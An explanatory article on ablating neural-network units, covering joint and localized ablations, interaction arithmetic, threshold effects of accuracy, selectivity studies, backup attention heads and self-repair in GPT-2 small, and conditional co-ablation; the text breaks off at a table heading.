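# Ablating pairs of units and units at chosen locations: what these tests show about which parts of a neural network matter

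## Removing one unit, two units, or a unit in one place

In an ablation, researchers disable part of a trained neural network, run the rest as usual, and measure how much worse the network performs. This helps them find out which parts the network relies on for a given task. The simplest design disables one part at a time, everywhere it acts. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still does it. Researchers can test for this with a joint ablation, which removes two or more parts in the same run. Removing a part everywhere also doesn't show where it matters, which may be only in one corner of an image or at one word of a sentence. Researchers can investigate this with a localized ablation, which removes a part only at chosen places.

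### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a list of numbers. Each later layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the constants in this calculation, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right.

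The smallest part of a network is usually a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides across the image and computes a value at every position. These values form a grid called a channel or feature map. A channel that responds to wheels has high values where the wheels are and low values elsewhere.

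Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running list of numbers for each token position. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and adds a mixture of information from those positions to the running list. A block of ordinary neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write one such layer as two sums:

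z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

Here x is the running list as it enters the layer, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the layer's heads, and x′ is what the next layer receives. Each head's output is one term in a sum, so ablating a head leaves the other terms in place, including x, which bypasses the heads.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to reason about. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts at a time. Each part corresponds to a sparse feature, which is a direction defined by fixed proportions of activity across many neurons. It is not settled whether the extra model is worth training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.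 Here, a *unit* is any neuron, channel, attention head, row of weights or sparse feature that an experimenter can remove on its own.

### What an ablation does

The experimenter first runs the intact network on a set of test inputs and measures its performance. The experimenter then runs the network on the same inputs, without retraining it, but replaces the chosen unit's output with another value, which later layers use in their calculations. In language models, the later layers sometimes compensate for part of the lost performance within the same run, an effect known as self-repair.

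The value that replaces a unit's output should carry no information about the current input. The simplest choice is zero. Another is the unit's average over many inputs, which keeps the unit near its usual level. A third is the unit's output on a different, chosen input, which is called activation patching. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also lists random noise. These choices can give different results for the same unit, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, the average and another input's value as different doses of one intervention.

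### Damage and interaction

Write Y for the performance of the intact network and Y(A) for its performance without unit A. The damage from removing A is

d(A) = Y − Y(A)

The measure might be accuracy, or the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a named wrong one. Damage can be negative, since some units make performance worse and their removal improves it. For two units, d(A,B) is the damage from removing both in the same run, and the interaction is

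I(A,B) = d(A,B) − d(A) − d(B)

Suppose that removing A lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 12. The interaction is then 12 − 2 − 3 = +7. A positive interaction is called super-additive because the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, and a negative one is called sub-additive. It is often more useful to rearrange the formula as [d(A,B) − d(B)] − d(A), where the bracket is the damage that removing A does once B is already gone. The interaction is therefore the change in A's importance when B is removed and, by symmetry, the change in B's importance when A is removed.

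Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same quantity, with the same sign, as the two-unit case of a general rule. The rule is that the damage from removing any set of units equals the sum of the damages from removing each unit alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more units.

Three toy networks illustrate the arithmetic. Each has two units, whose outputs a and b both equal 1. Ablating a unit sets its output to zero, and performance is the network's output.

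| Output | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | d(A) | d(B) | d(A,B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first network, either unit is enough to produce the output, so an experimenter who removed one at a time would wrongly conclude that the pair is useless. In the second, the output needs both units, so removing either one does all the damage, and adding the two single damages counts the same loss twice. In the third, each unit makes its own contribution. A positive interaction thus suggests that two units can stand in for each other, a negative one that both belong to a single chain of steps, and zero that they work separately.

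Chen and colleagues call these patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates, and they looked for them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right person's name. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections between units into the three types, then removed either one or two connections into the same receiving unit, 30 times for each receiver, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two AND connections moved the output about as far as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections moved the output markedly more than removing one. The OR result was nearly guaranteed, because the sorting step had already picked out connections whose removal alone changed little. Chen and colleagues also warn that the sorting can misclassify additive connections.

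Inferring a mechanism from the sign of the interaction can go wrong even when the numbers are exact. If the additive network's output is scored as right when a + b exceeds 0.5 and wrong otherwise, removing one unit leaves a sum of 1, which is still right, and removing both leaves 0, which is wrong. The damages are 0, 0 and 1 and the interaction is +1, although neither unit backs up the other in any interesting sense. With a cut-off of 1.5, the same network gives damages of 1, 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1. Accuracy applies a cut-off in the same way. It also has a floor. If one removal has already reduced a classifier to guessing, a second can hardly make it worse, so the pair will look sub-additive whatever the units do.

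The sign of the interaction reverses when the units are harmful. Suppose that two units form a chain that counts against the right answer, and the output is 2 − min(a, b). The intact output is 1, and removing either unit or both raises it to 2. The damage is −1 in all three cases, so the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The interaction is positive, as it would be if one unit stood in for the other, even though the units form a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such positive interactions in GPT-2 small, between heads that lower the score of the right answer and earlier heads on which that harm depends. A positive interaction also does not show that a unit switched on when its partner was removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the unit may have been opposing its partner all along.

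A pair interaction of zero can also mislead. Suppose the output is max(a, b, c) and the three units have the same positive value. Removing any one or two of them does no damage, so all three pair interactions are zero, and only removing all three shows that the network depends on the group. Testing larger groups soon takes too much computation, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

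### Removing a unit in one place

A convolutional channel produces a grid of H × W values for each image, one for each location. An ordinary ablation replaces all of them, while a localized ablation replaces only the values at chosen locations and leaves the rest unchanged. Localized ablation also works in language models, where an attention head or a neuron has a separate output at each token position. In a sentence of twelve tokens, for example, an experimenter can replace the output at the fifth token and keep the other eleven.

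The interaction formula also applies here, with A as the channel at one location and B as the same channel at another. For example, a channel that responds to wheels might have the value 1 at two locations, front and back. If a later layer takes the larger of the two values, removing the channel at either location alone does no damage, but removing it everywhere does damage of 1. If the later layer uses only the front value, removing the channel at the front or everywhere does damage of 1, and removing it at the back does none. Ablating the whole channel gives the same result for both networks, so distinguishing them requires ablating it at single locations.

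Each value in a late layer's map depends on a wide area of the image, and ablating a unit at one location leaves the other channels there intact, so the test is not equivalent to removing a patch of the image. A hole in an otherwise active map may also be a pattern that did not occur in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar pattern itself.

### Two studies of single units

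Much of the interest in these designs goes back to a disagreement in 2018 about single units. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) recount in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists had long concentrated on neurons with clear preferences, partly because they lacked the equipment to record others. Research on artificial networks had also paid much attention to selective units, such as those that respond to cats and little else. Ablation can help test whether these units matter more than others, and silencing one neuron is far easier in a computer than in a brain.

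Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three image classifiers: a small network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. A unit was a neuron in the first network and an entire channel in the other two. They set units to zero, having found that the average did more damage. For each unit they also computed a selectivity index,

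selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean activity on all other classes. A unit with a mean of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active only on cats scores 1.

The index predicted importance poorly. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it on the test loss (a measure of error) was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less, but nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. On ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the rest. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a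 summary for a general audience, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the measure was too coarse. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. To remove a unit, they set its incoming weights and bias to zero, and they recorded accuracy for each class separately. One channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class changes overall accuracy by about 0.06 points, so it was almost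 certain to go unnoticed in the average. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal in the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The largest of 365 class drops will be large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in the layer's activations instead of actual units, and the largest class drops were smaller. More selective units had larger worst class drops, although selectivity had failed to predict overall damage. Zhou and colleagues call this relation particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues call it relatively weak, with a correlation of magnitude about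 0.22, and note that some selective units are critical for a class while many others are unimportant. A prediction test may be more persuasive evidence. A simple classifier that used only the selectivity of units was fitted on three networks and tested on two others. It identified the class that each unit's removal would hurt most 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

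More recent experiments on other kinds of network support the same conclusion. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz from an audio model affected genre classification more than removing random neurons did. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as having counterparts in GPT-2. Setting these neurons to zero worsened the model's predictions of text far more than zeroing equally many other neurons from the same layers. Both experiments compare whole groups of neurons, so they don't show which neurons within a group could replace each other.

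Neither of the 2018 studies could detect units that can stand in for each other. If a network has two copies of a cat neuron and needs only one, each copy scores high on selectivity, but removing it alone does no damage. Morcos and colleagues saw this pattern in many of their units. The low correlations they found could therefore mean either that selective units are unimportant or that they are important but have backups. They recognized that copying the information in one direction to several others could protect a network against dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. They also removed units in growing groups, but in random order, and averaged the results over repeated orderings. This shows how accuracy changes with the number of units removed, but does not identify which pairs of units back each other up.

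For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units changed almost nothing. The results don't include the sum of the drops from removing the same units individually, so they don't show whether the combined effect is super-additive or sub-additive. The 28-point drop would be strongly super-additive if each of the five units lowered accuracy by 3 points alone, for a sum of 15, but sub-additive if each lowered it by 10, for a sum of 50. The search can also miss pairs of units that fully compensate for each other's removal. Removing either unit alone does no damage, so the search chooses neither as long as removing some other unit still lowers accuracy.

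## Pairs of hidden units in a digit classifier

In a small network, an experimenter can look for units that substitute for each other by removing them in pairs. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this with a classifier of handwritten digits in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They borrowed the approach from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue and observe which abilities the animal loses. Removing some pairs harmed performance more than the sum of the harms from removing each unit alone, and they concluded that the two units in such a pair represented the same features. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, in which the units have nothing in common.

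### Removing one unit

The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Meyes and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. To remove a unit, they set all its incoming weights to zero, which made its output zero for every image because the network had no biases.

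The 20 units in the first hidden layer differed greatly in importance:

| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

The drops in accuracy from removing units 12, 3, 20 and 19 individually add up to 96.1 points, which is more than the network's accuracy with all units intact. The drop from removing all four together would therefore have to be smaller than this sum, however the units work.

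Units 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as unit 6. A unit may matter little because it is idle or because other units can do its job. Meyes and colleagues found that the distribution of these four units' incoming weights had hardly changed from its random starting point, which suggests that they were idle. In 20 further networks, units whose weights had changed more during training tended to matter more.

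### Removing two units

Twenty units make 190 pairs. For each pair they presented, Meyes and colleagues separated the images that the network got wrong after removing either unit alone from those it got wrong only after removing both. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by the most for units 4 and 16. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still classified correctly when only one of them was removed.

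An image that fails only after the joint removal contributes +1 to the interaction, and an image that fails in all three runs contributes −1. The interaction for a whole digit is the average over its images, so a digit can have images that fail only after the joint removal without having a positive interaction. For the sixes, the two kinds of failure probably don't cancel. Removing unit 12 alone lowered accuracy on sixes by only about 30 points, so at most about 30% of them can have failed after both single removals, while more than 50% failed only after the joint one.

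Units 5 and 10 had the opposite effect on fives. Removing unit 5 improved accuracy on that digit by 3.14 points, removing unit 10 improved it by 0.45, and removing both improved it by 5.16. The MNIST test set has 892 fives, so these are net gains of 28, 4 and 46 images. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 14 images. Since a gain is negative damage, the interaction is negative, at −5.16 + 3.14 + 0.45 = −1.57 points. Meyes and colleagues nevertheless count this as another case of a joint effect larger than the sum.

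They described only a few striking pairs from one trained network, so their results don't show how common super-additive pairs are.

### Redundancy or a threshold

Meyes and colleagues attribute the excess to redundancy. They argue that the network fails only when no unit is left to represent the features needed to recognize a digit. Amjad, Liu and Geiger accept this explanation in a later revision of *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018).

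However, accuracy depends only on which output has the highest score. Suppose the correct digit's score is 3 higher than a wrong digit's, and two units each add 2 to this lead. One might respond to the loop of a six and the other to its stem. Removing either unit alone reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −1, so the answer is wrong. The network misclassifies the image only when both units are removed, as it would if one unit backed up the other, even though their contributions simply add.

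This can produce a large excess over a whole test set. Suppose that the two units each add 2 to the lead on all of 100 images. The lead is below 2 on 5 images, between 2 and 4 on 25, and above 4 on the other 70. Removing either unit costs 5 points and removing both costs 30, so the interaction is +20 points. More generally, if unit A always adds *a* to the lead and unit B always adds a smaller amount *b*, then

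I(A,B) = (share of images with a lead between *a* and *a* + *b*) − (share with a lead between 0 and *b*)

Both ranges have width *b*, so the sign of the interaction depends on how the leads are distributed. The interaction is positive if more images fall in the higher range than in the lower one. This is likely in an accurate classifier, because it gets few images right by a narrow margin. A positive interaction in accuracy is therefore likely even if the units work separately.

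The same argument applies to the improvement on fives. If the correct answer trails by 3 on an image of a five, and two units each push the score 2 in the wrong direction, the network classifies the image correctly only when both units are removed.

The same applies to larger groups. Meyes and colleagues tested VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, and found a layer in which removing 25% of the filters did little more harm than removing 10%. They suggested that other filters or layers might represent the same features. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that removing a small share of a layer barely reduced accuracy in three networks, so it concentrates on removing a random half of a layer. In both cases, each removal may have reduced the leads without changing many answers.

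*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) formalises the argument with a model in which the contributions of a network's parts add up to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. An ablation changes the answer exactly when the total contribution it removes favours the current answer and is larger than the margin. In one case Khemais constructs, the margin is 1 and each part contributes 1/2, so no single removal changes the answer. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would see what looks like self-repair, although the model has no repair mechanism.

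### Measuring the scores

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter can record the raw output scores in four runs: intact, without A, without B, and without both. The interaction is then calculated on the logit difference instead of on accuracy. Here are two networks that give the same right and wrong answers:

| | Lead when intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction in accuracy | Interaction in the lead |
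|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units contribute separately | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Either unit is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | +1 | +4 |

Meyes and colleagues report only counts of right and wrong answers, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

The wrong digit in the logit difference has to be the same in all four runs. Suppose a six leads an eight by 3 and a zero by 6, and two units each add 2 to its lead over the zero. With one unit removed, the closest wrong digit is still the eight, at 3. With both removed, it is the zero, at 2. Measured against the closest wrong digit, the damage is 0 for each unit alone and 1 for the pair, which looks super-additive. Measured against the zero throughout, it is 2 for each unit alone and 4 for the pair, so there is no interaction.

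Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for similar reasons. When many units contribute, accuracy can make important ones look irrelevant because none changes the answer alone, or make the one that happens to change it look solely responsible. Probabilities are continuous but can also distort the result, because adding 2 to a score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the score started. The logit difference doesn't show whether the right answer's score or the wrong answer's score changed, so it is worth checking each separately.

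Recent experiments on language models show that accuracy can miss large effects. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed five attention heads from OLMoE, a small open model, on the name-completion task that Chen and colleagues used. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. With such a small lead left, removing a few more helpful heads could change many answers, and someone looking only at accuracy might mistake those additional heads for backups. Xu recommends reporting both measures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise notes that an intervention can halve the logit difference while changing almost no answers.

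Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, compared single and joint removals in models that answer questions about images. They showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. They used only examples that the intact model answered correctly from memory. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 attention heads together switched the answer to the color in the picture in 68.4% of 212 examples. In 85.5% of those switched examples, no single removal switched the answer.

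Lietzow and colleagues found that removing these heads individually reduced the remembered color's lead by 0.2 to 1.7. The lead would have stayed the same if other heads had fully made up for the loss, so many partial contributions explain the results better than complete backups do, although the heads look like backups for one another when judged by answers alone. To test whether the contributions add exactly, one would have to compare the fall in the lead when the heads are removed together with the sum of the falls when each is removed alone. The pattern also varies between models, and in PaliGemma 3B, removing one head switched 58.7% of the answers.

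### Redundant information and joint information

A positive interaction in the scores would rule out the threshold explanation, but it wouldn't show that two units represent the same feature. In the digit network, the first hidden layer affects the output through a second one, whose units output zero when their summed input is negative. Suppose a second-layer unit raises the score of a wrong digit, and receives +1 from the rest of the network and −2 from each of two first-layer units. Its output is zero while either first-layer unit is intact and 1 when both are ablated. Either first-layer unit is enough to stop it from raising the wrong digit's score, but the two may respond to quite different strokes.

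Two units can also be redundant without interacting when ablated. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons with identical outputs on every input, each highly informative about the class. They are redundant because one could replace the other if its outgoing weights were adjusted, but ablation doesn't adjust them. If the next layer just adds the neurons' contributions, removing both changes the scores by the sum of the changes from removing each alone, so the interaction in the scores is zero. Comparing the units' activations directly is a better way to find duplicates. *Frivolous Units* (2019) estimates redundancy from activations and separately measures how many units random ablation can remove before too many answers change.

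Amjad and colleagues also describe two neurons that are informative only together. Each is either on or off, and the class is 1 when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, one neuron's state doesn't help predict the class, but the two states together determine it. If one neuron is set to zero, the network's answer depends only on the other and is right half the time. If both are set to zero, the answer is always 0, which is also right half the time. Each of these three ablations lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the interaction is −50. Removing either neuron alone therefore shows that the network's accuracy depends on it, even though a ranking by individual information would put both neurons last.

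The experiments by Amjad and colleagues show that redundancy can also distort comparisons between layers. They ranked neurons in digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the class, and then removed growing groups. Within a single layer, the more informative neurons generally mattered more. This was clear for networks with the usual nonlinear function, but not for those with a smoother S-shaped function or those trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations. Across the whole network the relation reversed, and removing the least informative neurons did more harm than removing random ones. This happened because neurons in the second layer were individually more informative, but the network could lose many of them with little effect. Taken alone, the whole-network result would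 seem to support the finding by Morcos and colleagues that selective units are no more important than others.

Amjad and colleagues tested a network that classifies small photographs. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons in its fourth hidden layer to destroy its ability to classify, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. They take this as a sign of high redundancy. Here too, the other 150 neurons may only have increased leads that were already large enough for correct classification.

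Researchers don't agree on which sign of the interaction indicates redundancy. If two heads compensate for each other, removing either one alone does little damage, but the compensation stops when both are gone, so the joint damage should exceed the sum of the single damages. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests all 15 pairs of six attention heads in a classifier of particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. It treats joint damage below the sum as the expected sign of redundancy, on the grounds that one head partly compensates when another is missing. That sign would be right if heads were added to an empty network, where a second copy contributes little once the first is in place. Joint damage was below the sum for all five pairs that included the most important head, which more likely means that the other heads depend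 on it, or that little performance remained to lose once it was gone.

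## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Attention heads in GPT-2 small give stronger evidence than the digit classifier that units can stand in for each other. When researchers removed the three heads that contribute most to the right answer in a simple language task, performance fell only slightly. Removing eight other heads along with these three did about twice as much damage as the separate removals added together. The researchers measured raw scores instead of counting right answers, so a cut-off in accuracy can't explain the extra damage.

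### The task and its circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is Mary's score minus John's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences with different names, places and objects, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

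A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads register that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the last token, four heads collect this information and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
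3. Also at the last token, three *name-mover* heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first measured each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit difference without passing through any other head. To remove a head altogether, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps information about grammar but not about which name occurs twice.

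Wang et al. found, to their surprise, that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then measured direct effects again with the name movers gone, and called the eight heads with the largest effects *backup name movers*. Four of these closely resembled name movers even in the intact model. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Later tests suggest that some of the eight, which were chosen only by direct effect, don't behave as backups.

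The circuit is incomplete even with the backup heads included. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the full model and from the circuit running on its own, then compared the resulting logit differences. The two values were close when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets of heads that made the two values differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

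### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had caused the backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation. They had the model complete statements of fact and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

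In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models running on general text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the score.

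Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a language model computes its final scores, layer normalization divides the running list by a measure of its overall size, S. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the list, so removing it makes the list smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the score as

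change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

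Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

They also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small move names on some ordinary text even when nothing is removed. The backups also moved names when given the running list that the name movers normally receive. These heads may therefore be ordinary name movers that contribute little in this task because earlier heads have already moved the name.

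Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different kinds of repair on the same task in larger models. When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the logit difference those heads had supplied. Of this 0.97, other heads and MLP layers provided 0.51, heads that suppress the right name provided 0.32 by suppressing it less, and normalization provided 0.14.

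Repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38. Some heads in the largest model still made up for part of the loss. When Gupta and colleagues removed a contribution of 0.85, the logit difference fell by 0.58 if these heads could respond and by 0.88 if they were held at their outputs from the intact model. Preventing the response increased the loss in all six models.

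### Removing the name movers and the backups together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from removing the name movers and the backups, separately and together. They removed each head by replacing its output with zero, used 96 sentences from one template, and repeated the experiment with four random samples. With no heads removed, the logit difference was 2.57.

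| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the name movers are unit A and the backups are unit B, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly less than the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. The excess therefore comes from removing the two groups together, as one would expect if one group backs up the other. For a random set of eleven heads, the damage was roughly additive. With all eleven name movers and backups removed, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model still gave the right name the higher logit in 71% of sentences.

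Gong and colleagues also measured direct contributions to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers:

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but ablating them reduced it by only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up for about 2.24. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, about half of this, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which probably lowered the right name's score less when the name movers were no longer raising it.

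### How conditional co-ablation works

Wang and colleagues found the backups by examining direct effects on a known pair of names. Gong and colleagues propose a more general method, conditional co-ablation, which doesn't require the experimenter to specify the right answer. The experimenter starts with a known set of heads, S, such as the three name movers, then measures the effect of removing each other head u, first from the intact model and again from the model without S. The method ranks these other heads by how much their effect grows when S is removed.

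The effect is a list of changes, one for the score of each token in the vocabulary. Let vᵢ be the change for token i and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives it. The size of the effect is

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

This is the variance of the changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't alter the model's predictions, and the formula gives it a size of zero. If two names each have a probability of 0.5 and removing a head lowers only one of their scores by 1, the size is 0.25. The score for head u is then

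score(u) = E(effect of removing u without S) − E(effect of removing u with S present)

This score ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a head that increasingly helps the right answer from one that increasingly hurts it. Squaring also gives more weight to heads that already have sizable effects. If the changes grow from 1 to 2, their squares grow by 3, compared with only 1 if the changes grow from 0 to 1.

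Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible in the intact model. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone, and let b be the output of a backup, which is 1 unless an experimenter removes it. The model's output is

q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so neither removing the backup head nor slightly changing its output has any effect. An irrelevant head could also output 1 without ever entering the formula. The two heads would have the same activation, sensitivity and single-removal effect, so any score based on these measurements must rank them equally. When q is 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers the output by 1, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

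A second proof shows how the method relates to interactions. It splits joint damage into single damages and interactions, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do. Write out this sum for S and u together, then subtract the sum for S alone. Every term without u cancels. After subtracting the damage from removing u alone, only the interactions between u and members of S remain. If S contains heads A, B and C, then

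[d(A,B,C,u) − d(A,B,C)] − d(u) = I(A,u) + I(B,u) + I(C,u) + I(A,B,u) + I(A,C,u) + I(B,C,u) + I(A,B,C,u)

The left side of the identity needs only four runs: intact, without u, without S, and without both. It gives the total of the seven interactions but not their separate values, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. Gong and colleagues apply the identity to the whole list of token scores before calculating sizes, so the score itself isn't a sum of interactions.

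Conditioning on a set can find backups that a search over pairs misses. In the earlier max(a, b, c) example, every pair interaction is zero. If S contains a and b, removing c does no damage while S is present but does all the damage once S is removed.

The method tests candidates one at a time, so it would still miss backups that fully replace each other. This is not a serious problem in GPT-2 small. With the name movers already removed, removing one backup causes an average drop of 0.102. The drops from eight separate removals add up to 0.82, compared with a drop of 1.02 when all eight are removed together.

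### Can the method find the known backups?

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking by | Name movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
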